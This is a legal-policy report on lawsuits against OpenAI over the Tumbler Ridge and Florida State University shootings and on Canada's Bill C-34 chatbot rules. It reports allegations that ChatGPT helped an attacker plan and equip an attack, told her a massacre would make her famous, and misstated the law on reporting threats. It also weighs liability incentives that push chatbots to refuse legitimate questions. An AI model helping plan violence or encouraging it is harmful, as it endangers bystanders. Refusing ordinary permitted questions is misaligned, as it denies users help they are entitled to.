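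When a company refers someone under a threshold of "imminent" danger, it gives the police a reason to send armed officers at once, even if a quieter visit or a call from a mental health worker might have been enough. If companies could instead say that they were worried but unsure, they could refer more people with less risk of harm. But someone would have to be available to make the quieter visit, and police who receive a stranger's name from a foreign company know much less about that person than a school knows about its students.

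## The lawsuits against OpenAI

Survivors, victims' relatives and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI in American federal courts over the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings. They argue that OpenAI should have warned someone about the attackers and that ChatGPT was a defective product. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on either argument in these cases.

### The plaintiffs and the courts

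| Plaintiffs | Court | Filed | Main complaint | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge survivors and families | Federal court, San Francisco | From April 2026 | OpenAI did not call the police, and ChatGPT helped the attacker | Amended complaint filed; OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| British Columbia government | Same court | 21 September 2026 | OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police | Joined in the amended complaint |
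| Vandana Joshi, widow of Tiru Chabba | Federal court, Florida | 10 May 2026 | ChatGPT advised the gunman and had no means of alerting anyone | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |

Seven Tumbler Ridge families had sued OpenAI by June, according to Unpublished's *Canadian mother sues ChatGPT's owner, alleging AI chatbot encouraged her daughter’s suicide*. By December, the court had consolidated more than thirty complaints before a single judge, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). British Columbia also blames OpenAI over the shooting, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. In Florida, a woman injured in the FSU attack has sued the company, and the state has filed a consumer-protection suit accusing it of aiding and abetting mass shooters.

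The usual remedy for negligence or a defective product is damages. Families can claim for deaths, injuries and trauma, but what a province can recover is less clear. In 1986 a California appeals court refused to let a county recover the cost of policing an anti-nuclear protest, because no statute allowed it. A British Columbia statute lets the province recover health care costs from wrongdoers, so the province might do better if the American court applied Canadian law.

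Courts can also order a company to change its product. In a separate suicide case, a Canadian mother wants a court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm.

OpenAI first tried to move the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada. In September it filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia's courts, because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument has some merit, since a court will have to work out what the RCMP would have done with a referral. But OpenAI is based in California, and British Columbia, whose interests the company had cited, sued it there three days later.

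The choice of country also affects how much the plaintiffs could win. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, currently at a little under C$500,000 per person, while California has no such cap in most injury cases.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Negligence law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

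In 1969 a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

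The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The duty arose from the special relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police had no such relationship with either the killer or Tarasoff, so the court found that they had owed her no duty, even though they had known about the threat and had detained him.

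All but four states now recognise some version of the duty, according to Lawfare, which considers it adaptable enough that it could extend to AI companies.

### Whether OpenAI had a special relationship with the attacker

The plaintiffs can argue that the Tumbler Ridge attacker confided in ChatGPT as a patient might in a therapist, over more than 10,000 messages, and that OpenAI could read all of them. OpenAI consults mental health experts on difficult cases, though it is unclear whether it did so in June 2025.

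The comparison is weak in other ways. A therapist accepts a patient, meets them and forms a professional opinion. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewers saw a few of this user's messages that software had flagged. The reviewers were more like the campus police, who learned of a danger without having treated anyone. There is also no established professional standard for what a reviewer at an AI company should have recognised.

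California's courts have recognized new special relationships. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom, because students depend on the university and it controls the setting. OpenAI had much less control. It could close an account but had no power over the attacker's home, school or access to guns.

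According to NPR, ChatGPT told the attacker that platforms like OpenAI are "legally obligated to report credible threats" of mass violence. OpenAI says it had no such duty, and a chatbot's mistake about the law doesn't create one, but the quotation is awkward for the company.

### Whether the victims were identifiable

The plaintiffs may have a harder time showing that there was an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a youth in custody had said that he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if he got out. The county released him to his mother without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, local parents or the youth's mother. The California Supreme Court ruled that the county had no duty to warn, because the youth had threatened a large group of children rather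 than a particular child.

The June 2025 messages seem to have been less specific than that. OpenAI says the attacker's chats never mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. Some of the scenarios she discussed with ChatGPT were set in a university dormitory and a shopping mall, so even someone who took them seriously might have looked in the wrong place.

The plaintiffs could reply that the court in *Thompson* mainly doubted that general warnings to the public would be useful, and that a confidential referral about one teenager in a small town would have been more useful and less disruptive. But the parents in *Thompson* also argued that the county should have warned the police, and the court rejected that claim.

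The Florida victims were easier to identify as a group, because the accused asked about a shooting at FSU and about crowds at the student union. But OpenAI isn't known to have read those messages before the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company, in a motion to dismiss apparently filed in Joshi's case, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Florida law may also be less favourable to Joshi than California's. A Florida appeals court declined in 1991 to impose a *Tarasoff* duty even on psychiatrists, although the state has since required mental health professionals to report some specific threats to the police.

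### A duty without a special relationship

The plaintiffs may not have to meet either condition. California requires a special relationship when a defendant merely failed to protect a victim, but if the defendant's own conduct made the harm more likely, the ordinary duty to take reasonable care applies.

The alleged help from ChatGPT therefore matters to the argument about calling the police. A company that has contributed to a danger, even unintentionally, may have to take reasonable steps to stop it, and alerting the police could be one of them. OpenAI would presumably cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), which involved a man who died after buying drugs through a website's discussion forum. The federal appeals court for the western states found that the site owed him no duty because its features were neutral and had not created the risk. The comparison is limited because other users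 wrote the messages on that forum, whereas ChatGPT composed its own replies.

If the court applies British Columbia's law instead, *Tarasoff* will be persuasive at most. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to someone injured by a guest who drove drunk. It said a duty to act can arise when someone creates or controls a risk, supervises a vulnerable person, or runs a business that carries responsibilities to the public. OpenAI is more like such a business than a party host, but there is no direct precedent for the comparison.

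Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs must show that breaking it caused their losses, which generally means proving that a referral would more likely than not have prevented the shooting. If the RCMP would have had a one-in-three chance of stopping the attacker, the plaintiffs would probably lose on this point, even though failing to call the police was a serious mistake. The plaintiffs argue that officers who already knew about the guns and the mental health calls might have recognised the need to intervene, but at trial they would have to show more than a possibility.

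### ChatGPT as a defective product

A product liability claim concerns how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company knew about the attackers. The victims took no part in the conversations at issue, but California also lets bystanders sue over product defects.

McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes how plaintiffs made this argument in earlier suicide cases. They alleged that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, and that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits when safer designs were feasible, such as one that refused reliably or ended dangerous conversations. They also alleged a failure to warn users about the product, which is a different claim from failing to warn the police about a user.

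These allegations follow the two tests for a design defect that the California Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The consumer-expectations test fits the most extreme quotations, because few people would expect a chatbot to tell a teenager that a massacre would make her famous, as ChatGPT allegedly did. It fits the Florida case less well, because ordinary users probably expect ChatGPT to tell them when a student union is busy.

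The test that weighs risks against benefits helps plaintiffs because, once they have shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. As evidence that a safer design was possible, the plaintiffs could point to Claude, which refused far more often than ChatGPT in the test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN. OpenAI could answer that a more cautious chatbot may also turn away innocent users.

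For the product liability claims to succeed, a court must first accept that ChatGPT is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. The appeals court that later decided *Dyroff* ruled against them because product liability law covers physical objects rather than the ideas in a book. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled. Neither ruling fits ChatGPT exactly. The more the plaintiffs rely on particular sentences ChatGPT wrote, the more their claim resembles the one about the mushroom guide, so they have good reason to focus on features such as memory, agreeableness and weak safeguards.

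### Foreseeability and causation

Foreseeability is easier to show in a product claim than in a claim for failing to warn. The plaintiffs need to show only that OpenAI could foresee people using ChatGPT to prepare violence, not this particular attack. OpenAI ran filters for violent content, so it was plainly aware of the danger. In a statement quoted by Martin, Joshi similarly says that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. The Las Vegas explosion, three months before the FSU shooting, supports her claim.

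Causation is harder to prove. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped with equipment the attacker is believed to have used. A jury that believes them could find that this help contributed substantially to the number of casualties, even if the attack would have happened anyway. Joshi's argument on causation is weaker, because ChatGPT's answers may have contributed little to the deaths at FSU.

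OpenAI can also argue that the attackers were responsible. A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, but courts are reluctant to find a break when the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. If OpenAI admitted that it had a duty to stop ChatGPT from helping mass shooters, it would struggle to argue that a mass shooting was unforeseeable.

OpenAI has made a related argument in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI cites its figures on refusals and referrals to professional help for the same purpose.

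A California jury can divide the fault between the attacker and OpenAI. A company found negligent would then pay only its share of the damages for pain and grief. The families could therefore win and still recover much less than their full losses.

### Free speech and Section 230

In its December motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI invoked users' First Amendment "right to receive information and ideas", NPR reports. Because the argument relies on users' rights, the company does not have to show that a chatbot has free speech rights of its own. The argument reflects a reasonable worry that if a company could be liable for any fact that a criminal later used, it might withhold those facts from everyone.

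The First Amendment does not protect all help with crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion at issue, that it intended to assist murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession, and the plaintiffs would struggle to prove intent. Their best evidence is that ChatGPT replied to one person who had described her own violent wishes, whereas a publisher knows nothing about an individual reader.

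The defence has little bearing on the June 2025 decision, because a call to the police would not have stopped the attacker or anyone else from receiving information. OpenAI could argue that the fear of being reported discourages people from asking questions, but that objection is weaker than the objection to a ban on answering them.

Neither NPR's account of the California motion nor Law360's summary of the Florida one mentions Section 230, the 1996 law that internet companies usually cite first. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another". That defence better suits a social network that hosts users' posts than ChatGPT, which writes its own answers. The law also wouldn't clearly defeat the claim about calling the police. In 2016 the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a woman to sue a networking site for failing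 to warn her about rapists who used it to find victims, because a warning would not have required the site to remove or edit anyone's posts.

### Rulings so far

Judges have so far decided only preliminary questions. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge chat logs, but gave the two sides 14 days to meet about how to file the conversations on weapons and explosives under seal. She did not address whether OpenAI was negligent. She called ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). This suggests that the chatbot's behaviour will matter at least as much as the decision not to call the police.

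In April 2026 another federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss a different suit over a death linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI had only asked him to leave the matter to another court because of the case brought by Suzanne Adams's estate, so he did not decide whether such claims can succeed. Hagens Berman, the firm that brought the suit, lists the ruling as a victory.

Verdicts against social media companies may be more encouraging for the plaintiffs. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to children who used their services. However, the jury did not have to decide whether a company should pay for harm that a user did to someone else.

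### How liability could affect monitoring

OpenAI is in a worse legal position over Tumbler Ridge than if it had never searched its users' chats, because the search led to a flag and an internal debate that a plaintiff can cite. If courts make companies liable only for dangers they know about, a company could reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers, deleting chats sooner, or encrypting them so that its staff can't read them.

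Early internet companies faced a similar problem. In 1991 a New York court found that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material on a forum it did not review. Four years later, another New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 in part so that companies would not be penalised for moderating.

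AI companies face other pressures besides lawsuits, though. After the first Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI announced more safeguards and kept referring users to the police. The company shows no sign of monitoring its users less, but ministers were also threatening to legislate, so its response doesn't show how it would have reacted to lawsuits alone.

Courts could discourage deliberate ignorance by holding companies liable for what they should have known, as *Tarasoff* does for therapists. The attacker's second account, allegedly opened on the same device as the banned one, would then be a strong example for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. But it is difficult to know when a company has looked hard enough. A company worried that a jury would judge it with hindsight might refer thousands of harmless people to the police. Keeping the requirement of an identifiable victim would limit such referrals,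 but it would also exclude the many future mass shooters who have no particular victim in mind.

There is some evidence that a duty to warn can backfire. In a 2014 comparison of American states, the economist Griffin Edwards found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims were associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways, so the estimate is uncertain. Users can also stop confiding in a chatbot, though AI companies can't select users the way therapists select patients.

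Under product liability, OpenAI would be responsible for a dangerous answer whether or not anyone had read the conversation, so it would gain less from not knowing what was said. Monitoring would help it find and correct bad answers before they did harm. The easiest correction might be to refuse more questions, including legitimate ones.

However, product liability would also give a company more reason to withhold alarming chats from the police, since they may be evidence of a defect. This incentive would be strongest for chats in which the chatbot gave the worst responses. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, quoted by ABC News, say OpenAI's leaders were "simply unwilling to call the police on their own product", which OpenAI denies.

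Also making companies liable for failing to report users would only partly correct this. Most users whose chats cause alarm never attack anyone, so a company that doesn't report them will usually face no lawsuit, while a report to the police immediately gives them a reason to ask for the chats. A company concerned only with its legal costs might still decide not to report.

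## Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would be the first federal law in Canada to impose duties on chatbot companies, but it would not require them to report dangerous users to the police. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would advise companies on when to contact the RCMP, and a minister would later have to recommend whether to make such reporting mandatory.

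The bill's short title is the Safe Social Media Act, and politicians have argued mostly about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Giansante reports that the chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George also wanted under-16s kept off AI tools, but the bill sets no minimum age for using a chatbot. The bill's chatbot rules are in the Digital Safety Act, the longer of the two statutes it would create. The text at first reading is the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

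### From Bill C-63 to Bill C-34

An earlier bill, the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63), died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, as did a separate bill on AI. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, The Tyee (2026) argued that this had left a gap in the law. Bill C-63 would not have filled that gap, because it covered social media and not chatbots. Had it passed, OpenAI could still have banned the future attacker in June 2025 without telling anyone.

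Bill C-34 keeps much of the earlier Bill C-63, including a "duty to act responsibly" and the Digital Safety Commission. C-63 would also have amended the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act, as its full title in the Department of Justice's *Bill C-63* (2024) shows. Bill C-34 relies on regulation instead.

### Which chatbots the bill covers

Section 2 defines a chatbot service as a system that meets all five of these conditions: it communicates over the internet; the public in Canada can reach it through a website or app; it converses in ordinary language with adaptive, human-like responses; its developer has not fully scripted those responses; and someone could use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all seem to qualify, because the last condition depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker intended.

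A model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer would probably fall outside the definition. A version of ChatGPT that only one firm's employees can use might not count as publicly accessible, although companies already watch corporate accounts less closely than others.

Under section 7, the duties would apply to chatbots with a "significant number of users", a threshold Cabinet would set by regulation. Cabinet could also designate a smaller service that poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada, so the duties might cover a companion app such as Replika.

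Section 11 exempts private messages between people on social media, but the Act has no such exemption for chatbot conversations. It would have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats with ChatGPT, but not any private messages on social media between the attacker and the woman in Washington state accused of conspiring with her.

### Searching and interrupting conversations

Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires a company to "proactively search content" on its service to identify harmful content. Nothing in this section would stop OpenAI from switching off the software that flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

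Section 51 requires a chatbot to "immediately interrupt its interaction" with a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, including themselves, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. A chatbot can do this only if something examines every message. Luke Neilson, vice-president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues in an Epoch Times article that companies will therefore have to "monitor everything".

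This is true in a narrow sense, but the law would not require the kind of monitoring OpenAI does now. A chatbot already processes each message to answer it. The model could recognise a stated intention and break off the conversation without creating a flag or alerting a reviewer, and section 51 requires nothing more. Neilson also worries that "crisis intervention services" could include the RCMP. Even if they did, the section directs the user to the service and does not send it the conversation.

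The section applies only if the user states an intention, and the Florida State University suspect never did so in the messages quoted in the press. It would apply more clearly to someone like the financial analyst who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. What would happen next is less clear, since many crisis lines deal mainly with people who are a danger to themselves. Section 52 lets the Commission add measures by regulation.

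### The chatbot's own answers

Section 49 requires adequate measures to reduce the risk that a chatbot will communicate harmful content, including content that incites violence. Section 53 requires the same for harmful behaviour, such as encouraging acts that could cause death, or manipulating users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people or from reality. ChatGPT did some of this, if the published quotations from the Tumbler Ridge logs are accurate.

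These sections apply much less to plain information. Under the bill's definition, content incites violence only if it actively encourages or threatens it. Offering "training, skills or expertise" is covered when it helps someone commit terrorism or violent extremism, but the bill defines both as having a political, religious or ideological purpose, which many school shooters lack. A neutral answer about how a shotgun works or when a student union is busy might therefore break neither section, although OpenAI's critics in Florida complain about those very answers. The Commission could cover such answers by adding to the list of harmful behaviours.

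### When a company should call the RCMP

Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what information it should provide, and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

OpenAI's threshold in 2025 was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The bill requires a similar level of harm and also excludes suicide, but it does not require the danger to be imminent, so a believable plan to harm others next year could qualify.

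It also requires less certainty. In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), a case about a police search, the Supreme Court of Canada held that reasonable suspicion requires a possibility rather than a probability, based on objective facts. Section 17 adds further uncertainty, because the company need only suspect that a risk exists. Read literally, the section would cover a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack. A company that reported everyone above that level would report a very large number of harmless people to the police.

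The Commission would not have to go that far. The phrase describes the content the guidelines cover, and the Commission would choose the circumstances in which companies should report it. It could require a named target, a weapon or a history of similar messages, and it might even restore a condition similar to imminence. It must consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner before issuing the guidelines. If it rejects a recommendation from the Privacy Commissioner, it must explain why.

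The guidelines could help even companies that already make referrals. In several cases, the police reportedly received only the user's side of a conversation, or a summary of it. The Commission could advise companies to send the chatbot's replies too, along with any signs that the user was joking or writing fiction.

### Penalties

A company that breaks the Act or its regulations could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Disobeying a Commission order or misleading the Commission is an offence with a maximum fine of C$20 million or 5% of revenue. For a company with revenue of C$20 billion, the percentages come to C$600 million and C$1 billion. A company that took all reasonable care has a defence.

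None of this applies to ignoring the section 17 guidelines, because they are neither part of the Act nor regulations under it. A company could decide against a referral that the guidelines recommended without owing a penalty.

Regulations under section 52 could arguably make reporting to the police compulsory, though this reading seems strained. They can require measures for situations in which a user expresses an intention to kill, and calling the police might count as one. But the bill makes the Commission consult the Privacy Commissioner before it issues even non-binding guidelines on contacting the RCMP, and it has no equivalent rule for regulations under section 52. It would be odd if the drafters had meant to protect privacy less when reporting is compulsory than when it is voluntary.

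The guidelines could still affect lawsuits. In *The Queen v. Saskatchewan Wheat Pool* (1983), the Supreme Court held that breaking a statute can be evidence of negligence. Official guidelines have less force than a statute, but after an attack, a victim's lawyer would ask why the company had not followed them.

A company that followed the guidelines could violate privacy law. PIPEDA requires either reasonable grounds to *believe* that the information relates to a breach of the law, or an emergency. A suspicion about an attack with no date might meet neither condition, and a guideline does not make a disclosure "required by law". The Digital Safety Act has no clause protecting companies that report someone in good faith, though Parliament could add one with a short amendment.

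### What companies would have to publish

Section 58 requires every regulated chatbot company to give the Commission a digital safety plan and publish a version of it. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police. It must also state how many notifications the company made, name each agency it notified and describe the circumstances of each case.

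The public would see less than the Commission. The published version must leave out the circumstances of a referral and any other details about it that could harm a criminal investigation. A company may also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical or commercial information, so it might try to withhold its exact criteria. The totals and the names of agencies should normally remain. This would improve on OpenAI's figure for the third quarter of 2026, which the company did not break down by country or agency.

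The words "if any" mean that a company without criteria can comply by saying it has none. Section 58 also does not expressly require figures for cases that reviewers decided not to refer, or for referrals that turned out to be mistaken. Both figures would be more informative than the number of reports to the police, which alone does not show whether a company was careful or careless.

### What would have changed in June 2025

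Suppose that the Act and the Commission's guidelines had been in force when OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account.

| Event | What the bill would have required | What it would only have recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Software searches chats and flags the account | Nothing | Nothing |
| She describes gun violence to ChatGPT | An interruption and a crisis service, if she expressed an intention to kill | Nothing |
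| ChatGPT replies | Adequate measures against encouraging violence | Nothing |
| Managers decide not to call the police | Nothing | A report to the RCMP, depending on the guidelines |
| OpenAI bans her | Nothing | Nothing |
| She opens a second account | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI reports on its work | Its criteria for contacting police, and the number of referrals | Nothing |

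A guideline close to the wording of section 17 would probably have recommended a referral. Some OpenAI employees reportedly saw signs of possible real-world violence, and reasonable suspicion roughly means a possibility based on objective facts. OpenAI had taken the messages seriously enough to ban her, which would have weakened any argument that they were fiction.

OpenAI's managers could still have decided against a referral. But they would have had to reject official advice, which is harder than applying a threshold the company wrote itself, and they would have known that the advice might come up in court. Their decision would not have appeared in the company's published figures, which include only the referrals it makes.

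Sections 65 and 66 would have let the employees who disagreed make submissions to the Commission and ask it to keep their names confidential. But the Commission is not an emergency service, and the bill does not require it to pass a warning to the police. The employees also could not have complained that the managers had broken the Act by staying silent.

Section 51 is hard to apply without seeing the June messages. If the attacker wrote only violent scenes, it might not have required ChatGPT to interrupt her. If she stated an intention, ChatGPT would have had to put her in touch with a person. However, doctors and police already knew her well and had been unable to prevent the attack.

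### The Charter Statement

The Canadian government must publish a statement on how each of its bills may affect rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Department of Justice's statement for Bill C-34, *Bill C-34* (2026), reached the House of Commons on 19 October, more than four months after the bill did. The statement is meant to inform debate and is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional.

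The department explains that section 2(b) of the Charter, which protects freedom of expression, covers almost any attempt to convey meaning, apart from violence and threats of violence. It would therefore protect a user's violent short story but not a real threat. The department also explains that under section 8, which protects privacy, a law authorising a search must intrude "no more than reasonably necessary" to achieve its purpose.

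Geist (2026) writes in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63, and that the new analysis concerns the age limit and age checks. Since C-63 did not cover chatbots, the government seems to have offered little new explanation of how its plans for chats and the police fit with section 8.

The government would probably argue that section 8 restrains the state, not a company reporting its own user. But section 8 can apply when the police ask for the information. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that officers had carried out a search when they asked an internet provider, without a warrant, for the name behind an account.

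The guidelines fall somewhere between these cases, because a public body would advise private companies, after consulting the police, on which conversations to hand over. In *R. v. M. (M.R.)* (1998), which concerned a school official who searched a pupil with a police officer present, the Supreme Court asked whether the search would have happened in the same way without police involvement. OpenAI was scanning chats and making referrals before the bill existed, which would help the government. The government would have a harder case if a company began scanning only because of the new law. Replacing "should" with "must" in section 17 would weaken the argument that companies are acting for themselves.

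The bill protects chatbot users' expression less than social media users' expression. Under section 32, social media companies need not adopt measures against harmful content if those measures "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The chatbot sections contain no such provision for a company to rely on when it decides how cautious to make its model, although the Commission must take expression and privacy into account when it writes rules. Parliament could easily add the same wording to the chatbot sections.

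### Whether the bill would cause over-reporting

The Justice Centre (2026) objects to the chatbot rules mainly because of the incentives they create. It argues in its August report that vague duties will encourage excessive censorship. Neilson adds that companies will pass "false positives" to the police to avoid large penalties. He also expects users to avoid sensitive subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental illness, and thinks some companies might leave Canada.

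His prediction about censorship is more convincing than the one about the police. A company can face a penalty if its chatbot encourages violence or fails to interrupt a user who intends it, so it has a reason to make the chatbot refuse more often. But it cannot face a penalty for declining to refer a user to the police, and a company that never did so could comply with section 58 by reporting zero referrals.

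However, companies already have reasons to report too many people, and published totals could add to the pressure if newspapers treated a low number, or zero, as negligence after an attack. Another argument for requiring figures on mistaken referrals is that they would give companies a reason to avoid reporting people unnecessarily.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has a similar concern but supports more transparency. Its executive director, Howard Sapers, said the bill's broad obligations would leave companies "tempted to over-comply" at the expense of expression and privacy. He wants clear, targeted rules. Section 51 is fairly clear about what a chatbot must do, but section 49 requires only "adequate" measures without defining the word.

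### Whether Canada needs a reporting duty

In a post on the website of CIPPIC, the University of Ottawa's technology law clinic, Giansante called for enforceable reporting obligations two weeks before the government introduced the bill. The post gives her own opinion, not necessarily the clinic's. She argued that where public safety is at stake, "no institution should be trusted to set its own reporting standards", especially if nothing happens when it fails to meet them. The bill partly does what she asked, since a public body would write the standard but could not enforce it.

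A separate federal statute already requires internet providers to notify the police when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using their service to commit a child sexual abuse material offence. They do not have to search for such material, and the law protects them from civil lawsuits if they report in good faith. Parliament could go further by creating a similar duty for threats to life.

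A duty to report violent messages would be harder to apply than a duty to report illegal images. A reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image without knowing anything about who uploaded it, but the meaning of a violent message depends on who wrote it and why. Diab opposed compulsory reporting for this reason in an essay that predates the bill. A duty would not remove that problem, but companies could be asked to report what they saw and leave the judgement to the police.

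Laidlaw's position in February was between these two. She wanted lawmakers to consider a reporting provision, but told The Canadian Press that sending every suspicion to the police was "just not workable". As she had wanted, Section 17 does not require imminence. Because the section is advisory, it is less likely to flood the police with reports, but companies can ignore it.

Geist (2026) argued for the position in his title, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, and section 58 goes some way towards it. He has since become one of the bill's most persistent critics, mostly over the age limit, but one of his complaints applies equally to chatbots. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) objects that the government has left dozens of important questions to future regulations and to a Commission that does not exist. Members of Parliament are voting on the police guidelines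 without knowing what they will recommend.

Bill C-34 covers chatbots, which was the main request in the February memo from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The centre's director, Taylor Owen, later appeared before the parliamentary committee studying the bill. In an exchange about hate speech, he asked Conservative members whether he had "a Charter right to receive amplified information". That is a reasonable defence of rules for social media feeds, but it does not apply to chatbots, because their private conversations are not amplified to anyone.

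Some AI safety advocates also welcomed the bill with reservations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an "important first step" but said its effect would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work* (2026).

### The proposed change to the Criminal Code

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants a Criminal Code amendment as well as regulation, and requested one in September. Diab considers the amendment unnecessary, given existing offences and the duties in Bill C-34.

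Existing law clearly covers a person who plans a murder with a chatbot's help, but much less clearly covers the company behind the chatbot. Under the code, an organisation can commit a crime through its "representatives", a term that includes directors, employees, agents and contractors. A chatbot is not an employee, and a court probably would not treat it as an agent. For crimes that require intent, such as counselling murder, prosecutors would generally have to prove that a senior officer was involved, or knew what was happening and failed to stop it. Florida's attorney general faces much the same difficulty in his criminal investigation of OpenAI.

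Criminal negligence requires only a reckless disregard for other people's lives, but when the accusation is that someone failed to act, the code also requires a duty "imposed by law". No Canadian statute required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025, and guidelines under section 17 would not create such a duty either.

Parliament has filled a similar gap before. After an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992, it amended the Criminal Code to make organisations easier to prosecute and to require anyone who directs other people's work to take reasonable steps to prevent bodily harm. Sharma is not known to have published draft wording, but a similar duty for companies that know of a danger through their chatbots would address her complaint about accountability.

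Convictions would still be rare. To convict a company of causing death by criminal negligence, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that its failure contributed significantly to the killings. In the Tumbler Ridge case, they would have to show what the RCMP would have done with a referral, which is hard to prove even in a civil lawsuit. An offence of failing to report a known threat would avoid this problem because the failure itself would be the crime, whether or not anyone died. The offence would also give managers a strong personal reason to report every doubtful case.

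Diab has the better practical argument on this point, at least for now. The fines in Bill C-34 are large, and the Commission could impose them before anyone was hurt. But they apply to failures in how a chatbot behaves. If Sharma wants a penalty for knowing about a danger and staying silent, these fines would not meet her demand.

### The bill in committee

After three days of debate in October, the bill went to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he appeared before the committee and said repeatedly that he was "open to amendments".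 The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

None of the amendments that MediaPolicy.ca describes would change section 17. The Conservatives want a narrower definition of hate speech. Laidlaw advised the committee to delay the age limit until the Commission can review companies' safety plans, and to specify that those plans must cover matters such as addictive design and "interactive safeguards". Miller has shown interest in extending the bill to large gaming platforms such as Roblox, where the Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly simulated a mass shooting.

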